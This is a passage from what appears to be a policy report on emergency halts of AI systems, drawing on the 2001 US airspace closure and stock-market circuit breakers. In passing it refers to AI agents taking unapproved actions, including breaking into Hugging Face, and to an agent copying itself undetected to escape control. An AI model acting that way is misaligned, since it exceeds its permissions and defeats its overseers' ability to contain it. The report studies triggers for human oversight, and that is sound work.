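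A controller in Boston realised at about 8:25 that hijackers had taken over American Airlines Flight 11, but no centre stopped other traffic until after the second crash in New York. The table combines the Commission's times with those given by AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, and by Dwyre, who worked from FAA records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 | Flight 11 hits the North Tower of the World Trade Center |
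| 9:03 | United Airlines Flight 175 hits the South Tower; Boston Center then stops departures from all airports under its control |
| 9:05 | New York Center declares "ATC zero": no aircraft may take off, land or pass through its airspace |
| 9:08 | A written order extends the New York stop to flights leaving the Washington and Cleveland areas for New York |
| 9:25 | The Command Center orders a national ground stop |
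| 9:29 | Advisory 031 puts the ground stop in writing |
| 9:37 | American Airlines Flight 77 hits the Pentagon |
| 9:42 | The Command Center orders every aircraft to land at the nearest airport |
| 10:39 | A notice closes all US civil airports |
| 11:06 | Advisory 036 suspends operations in the national airspace |
| 12:16 p.m. | The sky is clear of commercial and private flights |

All four hijacked aircraft had taken off by 8:42, so the ground stop could have prevented only further attacks. AIN could not tell how the 11:06 advisory differed from the earlier orders. The advisory may only have formalised them.

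Accounts differ on who gave the national orders. According to the 9/11 Commission, a manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether it wanted a national ground stop, and the Command Center ordered one while executives were still discussing it. AIN reports that the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, gave an oral order at 9:26, after one from the Transportation Secretary, Norman Mineta. The times in the two accounts are only a minute apart, and both accounts could be true.

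The sources disagree more about the landing order. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), published two weeks after the attacks, reported that the Department of Transportation closed the whole airspace at 9:25. Garvey told Congress that the order to land went out at 9:45. The 9/11 Commission attributes the order to Ben Sliney, who was on his first day as the Command Center's national operations manager. It reports that he gave the order at 9:42, when the centre learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon.

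The Commission's version is probably the best, because its staff checked official accounts of the morning against recordings and logs and found several of the accounts wrong. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, also supported Sliney at a 9/11 Commission hearing (2004), and added that people in the Department of Transportation had been reaching the same conclusion at the same time. So Mineta may have given a similar order, but the Command Center does not seem to have waited for it.

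The number of aircraft in the air is uncertain too. AIN reports that early estimates were 4,300 and that the FAA later settled on 4,546. Garvey told Congress that 4,873 aircraft were flying under instrument rules, a count that excludes aircraft whose pilots were navigating by sight. The counts may refer to slightly different moments.

Sources also disagree on how long the clearance took. According to FAA records, it ended at 12:16 p.m., about two and a half hours after the order to land. AIN reports that the last airliner over the continental US landed at 2:07 p.m., nearly four and a half hours after the order. A later AIN article gives the official time as 2:16, but this is probably a misprint for 12:16, since the article treats 2:07 as later. Most of the aircraft had presumably landed well before either time.

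### The plan for clearing the skies

SCATANA, short for Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids, was a Cold War plan for controlling air traffic during an attack on North America. The version in the Department of Defense's *Plan for the Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids* (1980) drew its authority from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, the Communications Act of 1934 and an executive order. The regional commanders of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace, could activate the plan, and the FAA had to carry out their instructions.

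SCATANA took effect automatically once the military declared an air defence emergency, meaning that an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles was probable, imminent or under way. A commander whose region was under attack could start it without waiting for the declaration. The FAA's regional centres would tell every pilot flying by sight to land, and apply any other restrictions the commander chose. A list of eight priorities determined who could still fly, with air defence and nuclear retaliation at the top and ordinary flights at the bottom. The commander could also shut down the radio beacons that aircraft used to navigate. A milder stage, Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT), covered threats that did not justify declaring an air defence emergency, and left the beacons on.

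The attacks of 2001 arguably met SCATANA's condition, since hostile aircraft were attacking the United States. But only military commanders could invoke it, and they knew less than the civilians at the Command Center, who knew by 9:25 that two aircraft had hit the towers and a third was missing. The 9/11 Commission found that NORAD's north-eastern sector had nine minutes' notice before the first hijacked aircraft crashed and no advance notice of the other three.

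AIN first reported that officials carried out key parts of SCATANA "without officially invoking that plan by name". But it later reported that FAA officials probably did not know the plan existed, and that the agency retrieved it from its archives for review after the attacks. Although the Command Center's actions resembled the plan, the people involved described them as ad hoc.

Some evidence suggests that the military did use powers agreed in advance. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Airliners as Weapons* reports that Canada's military took control of the skies under ESCAT. The Register (2001) learned from the FAA that the navigation aids had stayed on, and inferred that the military had either used ESCAT or declared an air defence emergency without fully carrying out SCATANA. That inference is weak, because SCATANA allowed commanders to keep beacons running. Civilians who were not following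 the plan ordered the ground stop and told aircraft to land, whatever the military declared later that day.

The 1980 version of the plan required regional centres to test their notification procedures every quarter and simulate diverting aircraft at least twice a year. The ideal time for clearing an area of non-essential traffic was twenty minutes. No real aircraft changed course in these tests. If AIN is right that officials did not know about the plan in 2001, either the drills had lapsed or they had done little to make the agency's senior officials aware of it.

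The last known full rehearsals were exercises called Sky Shield, which grounded civil aircraft across Canada and almost all of the US for five to twelve hours in 1960, 1961 and 1962, AIN reports. Garvey told Congress that the 2001 grounding was the first in American history, but the FAA has since acknowledged the exercises. Canada's transport minister, David Collenette, also told a House of Commons committee that Canadian airspace had never before been closed to commercial traffic. The exercises were much easier than the 2001 closure, since airlines had more than two months' notice of the 1961 one.

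### Whether Sliney had the authority

At the hearing, Slade Gorton, a member of the 9/11 Commission, suggested to Sliney that the two national decisions, "at one level at least", had not been his to make. Sliney agreed, but said he had believed he had the authority because his job was to keep the national airspace safe and efficient. He saw the ground stop as a natural extension of smaller ones already covering Boston, New York and most of the East Coast. Belger agreed that the Command Center had the authority and said its staff made ground-stop decisions every day, although not on that scale.

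The order to land had no such routine version. Sliney said that he and the centre's supervisors and specialists had been looking for something more to do, and that the crash at the Pentagon prompted the decision. Nobody criticised him directly afterwards, though he heard second-hand that someone had been surprised.

The ground stop is therefore best described as delegated authority, extended from a region to the whole country. The landing order was closer to improvisation approved afterwards. The FAA had a legal mandate to regulate the safety and security of civil aviation, so the order was within its remit. But it was unclear whether an operations manager could give the order alone, and Sliney gave it without first finding out.

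Sliney's confidence probably saved time. At 9:49 the Command Center asked headquarters about fighter aircraft, because any request for them had to come from headquarters. The person there did not know, and then said that everybody had just left the room. If Sliney had asked the same people for permission to land 4,500 aircraft, he might have waited a long time.

In 2004, Sliney lacked that confidence. By then he was an operations manager at a radar facility in New York, and an unidentified aircraft was approaching the city at 300 knots. NORAD asked whether he was requesting military intervention. Sliney did not know whether he was allowed to, so he asked NORAD and FAA headquarters on a shared line. They confirmed several minutes later that he was, but the aircraft had already passed Manhattan. It was on a civilian photography mission. This is one anecdote from the person involved, but it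 suggests that a power saves time only if the official knows about it.

### The order that did not reach the pilots

Authority to shoot down an airliner was much clearer. Before the attacks, officials understood that such an order had to come from the president and the secretary of defense, but it was hard to say where this was written down. When a commissioner asked in 2003, the 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record* reported that the president's authority was probably not in statute and would be in National Security Council documents.

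According to the 9/11 Commission, a military aide told Vice President Cheney some time between 10:10 and 10:15 that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington. Cheney authorised fighters to engage it almost without hesitation. He said that President Bush had already approved this in a telephone call. Bush remembered the conversation, but the investigators found no documentary evidence of it. Bush confirmed the authorisation in a call at 10:18.

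An officer at the White House relayed the shoot-down authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre. At 10:31 NORAD's regional headquarters posted it on an internal messaging system, where the north-eastern sector saw it. The sector did not pass it to the pilots, because its commander did not understand its implications and two senior officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The only orders the pilots over Washington and New York received were to identify each aircraft's type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order, and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft. They had shot down none, and the aircraft that prompted the order, United Airlines Flight 93, had crashed at 10:03.

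Meanwhile another group of fighters was taking off from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland. Their commander had heard second-hand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air, so he contacted the agency and took instructions from its agents, outside the military chain of command. Pilots who took off at 10:42 or later could decide for themselves whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney indicated that they had not known about these fighters, and the investigators found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

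Comparing the shootdown order with the landing order is not entirely fair. Shooting down an airliner is irreversible, and the pilots first have to find the right one. Controllers could land every aircraft without knowing which were dangerous, and a mistaken landing mostly wastes time and money. The officers who held back the shootdown order were arguably right to be careful, since one aircraft that officials in the White House shelter wanted shot down was a medical helicopter.

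Still, the episode suggests that clear authority is not enough. The right person had the power and quickly agreed to its use, but the order took at least 16 minutes to get from Cheney to the sector and never reached the pilots it was meant for.

The FAA and the military had agreed in advance on a procedure for requesting fighters, but it was slow for a related reason. Controllers had to report a hijacking to FAA headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon for an escort. The Pentagon would seek approval from the defense secretary's office and then send orders through NORAD. The procedure assumed that the hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be plenty of time, and that the hijackers did not mean to crash. Boston Center got the first fighters launched by ignoring the procedure and calling the military directly.

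### What the revised plan changed

The Department of Defense's *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006) replaced SCATANA and took the name of its milder stage. Military commanders still decide when to activate the plan, but they must now consult the heads of the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration before formally doing so, and try to get the defense secretary's approval if there is time. For threats that fall short of an air defence emergency, the departments of defense, transportation and homeland security must agree that restrictions are warranted. Under the old plan, a commander could impose the milder stage and, if time was short, inform the FAA's administrator afterwards.

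The new plan also changes how orders are sent. Under SCATANA, each commander instructed the regional centres directly, and the centres were not required to check that an order was genuine. Commanders now send their orders to the Command Center, which passes them to the regional centres. The new plan also requires a secure line and a call back to the commander, which takes longer but makes a false order less likely to succeed. Commanders also announce restrictions on the Domestic Events Network, a permanent conference call that links air traffic centres and other agencies. *Looking Back on 9/11*, an account by the FAA's historian, Kraus, calls the network one of the most enduring reforms to follow the attacks.

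Each regional centre must have its own plan for landing or diverting all aircraft quickly, and review it every year. That may be the most useful change, because it prepares the people who would do the work. The required tests, however, went from quarterly to yearly.

The revision does not let anyone in Sliney's position trigger the plan. It improved communication between the FAA and the military, which had clearly failed, but it also added consultations that nobody carried out before the successful orders of 2001. These might take only a few minutes over the shared line. If the revised plan had been in force that morning and Sliney had felt bound by it, the order to land could easily have come later.

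### Canada and the diverted flights

Canada's Aeronautics Act explicitly allowed only the transport minister to issue emergency orders, as David Collenette, who was then the minister, recalls in *David Collenette on 9/11*. When the US closed its airspace, he was in a van between Montreal and Ottawa with two colleagues and three mobile phones. Officials in Ottawa worked out the options, explained the consequences and got his decision within minutes. He did not consult the cabinet or the prime minister, who called to support him at about 1:20 p.m.

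Transport Canada, the minister's department, opened its emergency centre at 9:21 and began directing diverted flights to Canadian airports at 9:45, as soon as the US order came. At 10:00 Collenette stopped all departures except military, police and humanitarian flights. Unlike the Americans, he let aircraft already over Canada continue to their destinations, which caused less disruption.

Flights over the Atlantic were more difficult. The US had refused to let them in, apparently without considering that it did not control most of that airspace. The International Civil Aviation Organization had assigned the western North Atlantic to Canada and the eastern part to Britain. Canadian and British controllers worked out which aircraft had enough fuel to return to Europe, and ordered them back in little more than five minutes. Collenette puts the number of aircraft turned back at over 250, and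 Transport Canada puts it at 270. Another 224 passenger flights, with more than 33,000 people aboard, landed at 17 Canadian airports.

Collenette sent most of the Atlantic flights to the eastern provinces. He worried that hijackers might crash into the towers of Toronto or Montreal, or turn towards nearby American cities before fighters could catch them. The eastern airports had long runways, a legacy of wartime supply flights to Britain, but few facilities for so many people. Gander, a town of about 10,000 in Newfoundland, took in 38 aircraft and more than 6,600 people, according to Cader's *Four Days in September*. Many passengers had to stay aboard for 16 hours or longer while officials screened them.

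Very little of this followed an agreement made for the purpose. Under SCATANA, air traffic controllers and the military were to handle international flights past the point of no return case by case. Cader writes that nobody in Ottawa had imagined such a scenario. Staff had designed the emergency centre for an earthquake on the west coast, and had used it for an ice storm and an airliner crash. Collenette recalls that nothing was written down and that officials relied on personal relationships. He recalls first speaking to Mineta at about 4 p.m., but Transport Canada's chronology puts their call at 5:30.

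The US and Canadian air traffic systems were already in contact, partly by luck. According to *Nav Canada Tackles Emergency* (Kaduck, 2007), a manager at Nav Canada, the company that runs Canadian air traffic control, happened to be visiting an FAA facility that morning and passed on the news. Jurisdiction was also already settled, which probably helped more. Everyone knew which controllers were responsible for each part of the ocean, so Canada and Britain could divide the work without first negotiating who was in charge.

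Canada also had little choice. Sending back aircraft that lacked the fuel to reach Europe would have killed the people on board, so Canada accepted a risk that the US had pushed onto it without asking. If one government asked another to disconnect a data centre, the second would be under less pressure to agree, because refusing would seldom have such immediate and visible consequences.

### Explaining the speed

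Legal authority alone explains little of the speed. The US closed its airspace with doubtful authority at the operational level and Canada with clear authority at the top, yet both acted within minutes of deciding they had to. Canada's arrangement was also fragile, because only Collenette could lawfully give the orders. Cader reports that most of the phone batteries in his van were dead by the time it was half an hour from Ottawa. If they had failed earlier, nobody could have lawfully taken his place. The US guidance for nuclear sites addresses this weakness by naming a deputy in advance.

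Everyday practice is a better explanation, at least for the ground stop. Controllers knew how to issue one and airlines knew what it meant. The order to land was new, but AIN reports that airliners generally continued to the first suitable airport, which in most cases was their original destination. Southwest Airlines had to divert only three aircraft. Landing was harder for long-distance flights and at crowded airports, but it was still something pilots did every day.

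The closure also required skilled staff and willing pilots. The FAA had about 17,500 controllers, and airlines relayed the order to their crews through their own data links. The air force was likely to intercept the few pilots who defied the ban, and on 12 September two fighters escorted a small Cessna to the ground in West Virginia.

The FAA's chain of command carried orders very quickly from the Command Center to the regional centres and out to the aircraft, but information and requests going up to headquarters tended to stall. John Lehman, another commissioner, called headquarters a black hole at the 9/11 Commission hearing. The Command Center had similar trouble with messages sent to it. Boston Center asked it to warn cockpits across the country to tighten security, and the inquiry found no evidence that it did. Sliney testified that the request never reached him. Managers had divided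 up the work that morning, and a colleague was covering his desk and telephone.

Prior authority therefore mattered mainly because Sliney believed he could act without asking. He believed this because stopping traffic was part of his job, and an order from his post could reach every aircraft. For AI, this suggests giving emergency powers to people who already routinely suspend accounts or isolate computers, and making sure they know how far those powers extend. If a treaty gave the same powers to a minister or a new international body, the law might be clearer but the response slower.

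The 2001 closure is a single case in which everyday practice, skilled controllers, cooperative pilots and a control point were all present, so we cannot tell how much each contributed or whether the closure would have worked without one of them. Unusually good weather also made it easier to land thousands of aircraft at short notice. A national operations manager who was less sure of his authority might have telephoned headquarters before acting. Much of the evidence about motives comes from officials describing a success in which they took part, and nobody knows whether the closure prevented another attack.

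## Stock market circuit breakers and triggers set by a number

Somebody had to decide, on poor information, to close US airspace in 2001, but halting the US stock market requires no such judgement because a computer checks a share index against a preset number every second. The exchanges and their regulator have replaced that number three times since 1988, which suggests that the right number is hard to choose, even for something as public and well measured as share prices.

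### How a US halt works

The rule measures each fall from the value of the S&P 500 when the market closed at 4 p.m. on the previous trading day. Early in the morning, the system that collects and distributes US share prices calculates the index levels 7, 13 and 20 percent below that close and sends them to its subscribers. Regular trading begins at 9:30 a.m., and from then on the system receives a new index value every second. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at their regulator's request, describes what happens when the index reaches the first level:

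1. The system sends a breach message to its subscribers.
2. The exchanges stop trading, and each one issues a halt message for every share it lists.
3. After 15 minutes, each exchange sends resume messages for those shares and reopens them by auction.
4. Other trading venues start again in a share once its main exchange has reopened it.

A fall of 13 percent sets off the same steps, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. After that time, trading continues unless the fall reaches 20 percent, so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m.

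Suppose the index closes at 8,000 on a Monday. Tuesday's triggers are 7,440, 6,960 and 6,400. If the index falls to 7,440 at 11:00 a.m., trading stops until 11:15. If it recovers and falls to 7,440 again after lunch, trading continues, because the first trigger can stop trading only once a day. A fall to 6,960 at 3:20 p.m. would stop trading for another 15 minutes, but the same fall at 3:30 would not. At 6,400 the market closes until Wednesday, when the exchanges use new triggers based on Tuesday's last prices.

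According to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020), a guide from one of the two official share price feeds, the New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and their smaller competitors all stop trading when the breach message arrives. FINRA, the body that supervises brokers, halts off-exchange trading. Options exchanges must also stop.

CME, the Chicago exchange where investors trade futures (contracts on the future value of the S&P 500), has a different regulator from the stock exchanges and does not take the share price feed. Its staff stop trading by hand when they hear of the breach on a conference call. So even this halt, the most automatic of the three precedents, relies on a phone call to pass from one regulator's jurisdiction to another's. An AI halt across several countries would have to cross many such boundaries.

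### How the exchanges arrived at the number

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. The presidential task force that investigated the crash observed that breakdowns in parts of the market had acted as circuit breakers. It advised designing trading halts in advance instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

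Supporters of AI emergency powers make much the same argument, but it is stronger for markets. A market in free fall eventually runs out of buyers and trading stops, so the choice is between an orderly stop and a disorderly one. A spreading AI system has no obvious point at which it would stop by itself.

The table shows the main versions of the rule.

| Adopted | Measure | Triggers | Length of halt |
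|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow, in points | 250 and 400 (12 and 19 percent at the time) | One hour and two hours, cut to 30 and 60 minutes in 1996 |
| January 1997 | Dow, in points | 350 and 550 (about 5.4 and 8.5 percent) | 30 and 60 minutes |
| April 1998 | Dow, in percent, converted to points each quarter | 10, 20 and 30 percent | 30 minutes to the rest of the day, depending on the level and the time |
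| 2012 | S&P 500, in percent, recalculated daily | 7, 13 and 20 percent | 15 minutes, 15 minutes and the rest of the day |

The first version failed because its triggers stayed fixed while share prices rose. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was only 4.5 percent of the Dow. In January 1997, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved higher triggers and planned to develop a procedure for reviewing them at least once a year, according to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

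The new thresholds had been in place for nine months when, on 27 October 1997, the Dow fell 350 points, by then about 4.5 percent, and trading stopped for the first time under the rule, at 2:36 p.m. It resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the fall had reached 550 points. Because this was in the last hour of trading, the market closed for the day.

SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. The two triggers were also close together, and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling after the first halt, which traders call the magnet effect.

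A trigger needs a unit that keeps its meaning as the system grows. An AI rule triggered by a fixed number of computers or amount of computing power would go out of date in the same way, and probably sooner, because computing capacity grows much faster than share prices did in the 1990s.

The percentage triggers of 1998 solved that problem but were too high for the next crisis. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow lost about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., just short of the 10 percent trigger, and recovered within minutes. Even if it had fallen 10 percent, trading would have continued, because the rule allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m.

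The index also didn't show how unevenly prices had fallen. About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their price at 2:40 p.m., while the others fell further and a few traded for a penny. At about 2:45 CME's own system paused S&P 500 futures for five seconds because they had fallen 5 percent very rapidly. The market-wide rule depended only on the size of a fall, not its speed. Share prices began to recover at around the same time as the CME pause, but this does not prove that the pause caused the recovery.

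In 2012 the SEC approved lower triggers, shorter halts and a later cut-off. It also approved replacing the Dow with the S&P 500, which covers many more companies. It approved a separate system for shares that crash on their own, which pauses trading in an individual share when its price moves too far.

The MWCB Working Group compares these revisions to the swings of a pendulum and says that in 2012 the industry in effect split the difference. The 7 percent trigger was therefore a response to one threshold that proved too low in 1997 and another that proved too high in 2010, rather than the product of a theory of when markets break down. This is a reasonable way to choose a number, but only if the system can survive the failures involved.

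### The four halts of March 2020

No fall was large enough to trigger the 2012 rule until the COVID-19 pandemic reached the US. The index then fell 7 percent on four days within two weeks.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
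| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The main evaluation comes from the MWCB Working Group, whose members represented the exchanges and FINRA, which run the circuit breaker. Its advisers came from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial, which are among the largest investors and traders in US shares. The group therefore had excellent data and understood the mechanism well, but it also had some interest in finding that the circuit breaker had worked.

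The group compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. It measured how many shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions, how much quoted prices moved from second to second, how many shares traders were offering to buy or sell at the best prices, and how often trading in individual stocks had to pause after the market reopened.

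The halts themselves went well. More than 9,000 shares and other securities stopped trading on time each time, as did about 900,000 series of options. Options exchanges cancelled around 5,000 trades made after the halts began. CME halted trading manually, which took about a minute. About 4,400 contracts traded before it finished, and it cancelled none of those trades. After each halt, every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the scheduled end.

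People had also prepared for each halt. Futures had fallen to their overnight limit before three of the four, and each time the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the trigger. Traders were initially unsure how procedures differed between exchanges, but they learned a good deal from the first halt. This resembles the finding from September 2001 that familiar procedures matter at least as much as formal authority.

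Whether the halts did any good is much less clear. The group concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. Its main evidence was that prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but called the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Prices normally move most at the start of the day and then settle, with or without a halt. The prices of some securities moved more after the halt than before it.

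The SEC's reading is the better one. The index later fell below the trigger level on all four days, and nobody can know how far it would have fallen without a pause. The March 2020 halts do show that a numerical trigger can stop a very large system almost immediately and let it restart. That speed would be useful for an AI halt, but we would need separate evidence that the pause itself helps.

#### Changes the exchanges rejected

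In 2016 a subcommittee that advised the SEC had suggested raising the first trigger back to 10 percent, partly because of evidence from China that selling intensified as prices neared a 7 percent limit. The MWCB Working Group disagreed, reasoning that the trigger was not too sensitive because the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962. Because of what happened in 1997, the group also opposed lowering the trigger to 5 percent to match the overnight limit on futures. CME instead raised the overnight limit to 7 percent.

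Because three halts had come so soon after the opening, an earlier task force of exchanges, regulators and traders had considered exempting the first minutes of trading from the rule. The options were to start measuring at 9:45, set a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes, or rely on futures prices to signal a 7 percent fall and halt trading only at 13 percent. After 9 March, several members doubted that such early halts made sense, but they changed their minds as more halts followed. They decided that keeping a simple, familiar rule was better than adopting a more refined but untested one, and the Working Group agreed.

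The group did recommend an independent backup for calculating the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, calculates it separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but the group still considered the company a single point of failure. The group also wanted all exchanges to require their most important member firms to take part in a test every year.

When the SEC made the rule permanent in March 2022, it approved these tests and required the exchanges to report on any halt within six months. The exchanges must also review the rule whenever the market falls more than 5 percent, even if trading never stops. A near miss like the flash crash would now automatically lead to a review. Few of the AI proposals include a similar requirement, although a serious incident in which a trigger did not fire would be at least as informative as one in which it did.

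### Korea's ten halts in 2026

South Korea has a similar rule. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), trading stops for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8 percent and again when it falls 15 percent, and a 10-minute auction follows each halt. At 20 percent, the market closes for the day. The 8 percent fall must last more than a minute before trading stops, which keeps a momentary distortion from setting off a halt but would also delay the response to a real crash.

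On 4 March 2026 the Korea Exchange halted trading on the KOSPI and the smaller, technology-heavy KOSDAQ (The Korea Times, *KRX activates circuit breaker on KOSPI, KOSDAQ, halting trade for 20 minutes*, 2026). By late June, trading on the KOSPI had been halted five times that year, out of eleven times in its history (Herald Business, *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone*, 2026). It was halted on 28 July and again the next day, when investors sold semiconductor shares over doubts about spending on AI (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The tenth halt of the year came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

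The index moved differently after different halts. On 9 March its loss had shrunk to about 6.5 percent by mid-afternoon, according to Financial News (2026). On 26 June, more than an hour after trading resumed, it was still down 8.4 percent (Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 8% on Heavy Foreign Selling* (2026)). On 13 July it was slightly lower an hour into the halt than at the start, according to NewsTomato's Korean report *코스피, 7000선 붕괴…서킷브레이커 발동* (2026). These snapshots from news reports are even weaker evidence of cause and effect than the American figures.

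The main market halted trading six times before 2026 and ten times between early March and early November of that year. There may have been ten real emergencies, or a fall that used to be exceptional may have become common, because the index depends heavily on Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two chip makers whose shares had become very volatile. A trigger set as a percentage adjusts for rising prices but not for rising volatility.

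In the US, the S&P 500 suffered a long decline without coming near a trigger at the close. It fell 4.36 percent on 5 November 2026, its largest one-day fall since April 2025 (日本時事新聞, *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ*, 2026). By 20 November, when it lost another 3.7 percent, it was more than 10 percent below its October peak (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). The longer decline didn't count towards a trigger because the rule measures each day's fall separately. That is sensible for a rule meant to interrupt panics. But if loss of control over AI is more likely to emerge gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects, a trigger that measured change over a day could miss it completely.

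### What number could trigger an AI halt

The MWCB Working Group compared the S&P 500 with eight possible replacements, and its reasons for keeping the S&P 500 are a useful list of what a numerical trigger needs. The measure should cover most of the system and be hard to distort, and the people it affects should know it and understand how it is calculated. The group preferred an index to the price of any single product because a sudden imbalance of orders can distort one price. On 21 December 2020, for example, the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second.

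The rule's history shows that a trigger set by a number also needs a unit that keeps its meaning over time and enough past data to show how often a given reading occurs in normal conditions. Although the SEC's staff could look back to 1945, the exchanges still had to try several numbers.

AI has no public, continuous and agreed measure comparable to a stock index. Proposals for AI emergency powers mostly describe conditions that somebody has to judge, such as "red lines" or levels of severity. The closest equivalent to a numerical trigger is a single event, such as one case of smallpox or one loss of control under the alarm that Gomez and colleagues want. A single-event trigger needs no calibration, but somebody still has to establish that the event has happened, and the developer who would have to admit it may be especially reluctant to do so.

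Other measures are conceivable, and each has a serious gap.

Investigators could count infected computers, as they did for WannaCry. The count would measure spread directly and mean much the same in every country. But investigators can count only the infections they find, so the number would stay low while an agent copied itself undetected.

A developer could count its agents' unapproved actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would surely have exceeded any reasonable limit. But investigators established the total only afterwards, whereas the value of the S&P 500 is available every second.

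Cloud companies already meter computing power and network traffic continuously, but the data are private, and ordinary customers often cause sudden increases in both. Each company sees only its own machines, and none sees household devices.

The numbers that developers use most are scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, for example in the internal triggers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These scores can show that a model might be able to escape control, which is a good reason for stronger safeguards, but not that it is escaping, just as a share's past volatility can't show that it is crashing now.

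Governments could instead base the trigger on harm, such as the number of hospitals or power stations out of service. Nobody would need to identify the cause first. This works for markets because the remedy is the same 15-minute pause whatever made prices fall. But the right response to a failing power station depends on whether an AI system, a storm or a human attacker is responsible, and disconnecting data centres would help only if it was an AI system. It might also be too late for containment by the time the harm reached the trigger.

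Another difficulty is who would supply the number. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the S&P 500 but does not run the exchanges that have to halt trading. For most of the AI measures, the company holding the data would also be the one whose systems the trigger would shut down. Outside auditors or automatic reporting to a regulator might reduce this conflict of interest, and the exchanges' request for an independent calculation of the S&P 500 is a modest precedent.

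A single number for all AI incidents therefore looks out of reach for now, but smaller triggers look feasible. After 2010 the SEC added limits for individual shares alongside the market-wide rule. An AI developer could likewise set limits on spending, outgoing connections or the number of copies running for an individual agent or group of machines. The developer gets these figures in real time and knows what is normal for its own systems. Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit breakers for accidents are roughly of this kind.

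Such limits would sometimes be wrong, which is tolerable if they only isolate one group of machines for a short time. The exchanges could tolerate an unnecessary halt in 1997 because the market reopened the next morning, and missing the flash crash in 2010 because the market rebounded within minutes. A developer could likewise adjust its limits after each false alarm. A mistake would do far more harm if a government cut off national networks based on an untested number.

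## Whether people behave differently once the trigger is known

The thresholds for halting trading in US shares are public, so traders can see a halt coming. If enough of them sell early to avoid being locked in, the index reaches the threshold sooner, and may reach one it would otherwise have missed. Economists call this the magnet effect. In global health, the alarm may instead come late, because a government that expects other countries to close their borders has a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak.

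### Why a coming halt might speed up a fall

The idea that a known trigger changes behaviour goes back to *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994). It models traders who have no special information about a share but need to trade it over two periods. Without a circuit breaker, they spread their orders over both periods. When there is one and the price nears the limit, they place their later orders early in case a halt stops them from trading. This rush makes prices swing more and a halt more likely.

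Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that ordinary risk-taking can produce a similar rush. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) has two investors who trade one stock over a single day and disagree about how fast its dividend will grow. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares, and adjusts the holding as news arrives. While the market is open, the price is an average of what the stock would be worth if each investor were alone in the market, weighted by their shares of total wealth:

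1 / price = (optimist's share of wealth / optimist's valuation) + (pessimist's share of wealth / pessimist's valuation)

If the circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day, the price at that moment is the lower of the two valuations.

The reason is the optimist's debt. If the news gets worse while trading is stopped, the optimist cannot sell, and the debt could wipe them out. They therefore sell enough shares to repay all of it before trading stops. The pessimist has to take those shares, but will do so only at a price they consider fair, however little of the total wealth they own.

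Suppose the optimist has 90 percent of the wealth and values the stock at $100, while the pessimist values it at $98. In an open market the price is about $99.80. At the moment of closure it is $98, although neither investor has changed their mind about the company.

Both investors anticipate this, so the price starts to fall before it reaches the threshold. Bad news now lowers the price more, because it brings the closure nearer as well as reducing the expected dividend, and so volatility rises. In the draft's main example, which has a 5 percent threshold, the price a quarter of the way through the day can be 1.2 percent lower than it would be without a circuit breaker. Volatility at the threshold is 6 percent, almost twice the normal level. The effect is weaker later in the day, when a closure would trap investors for less time.

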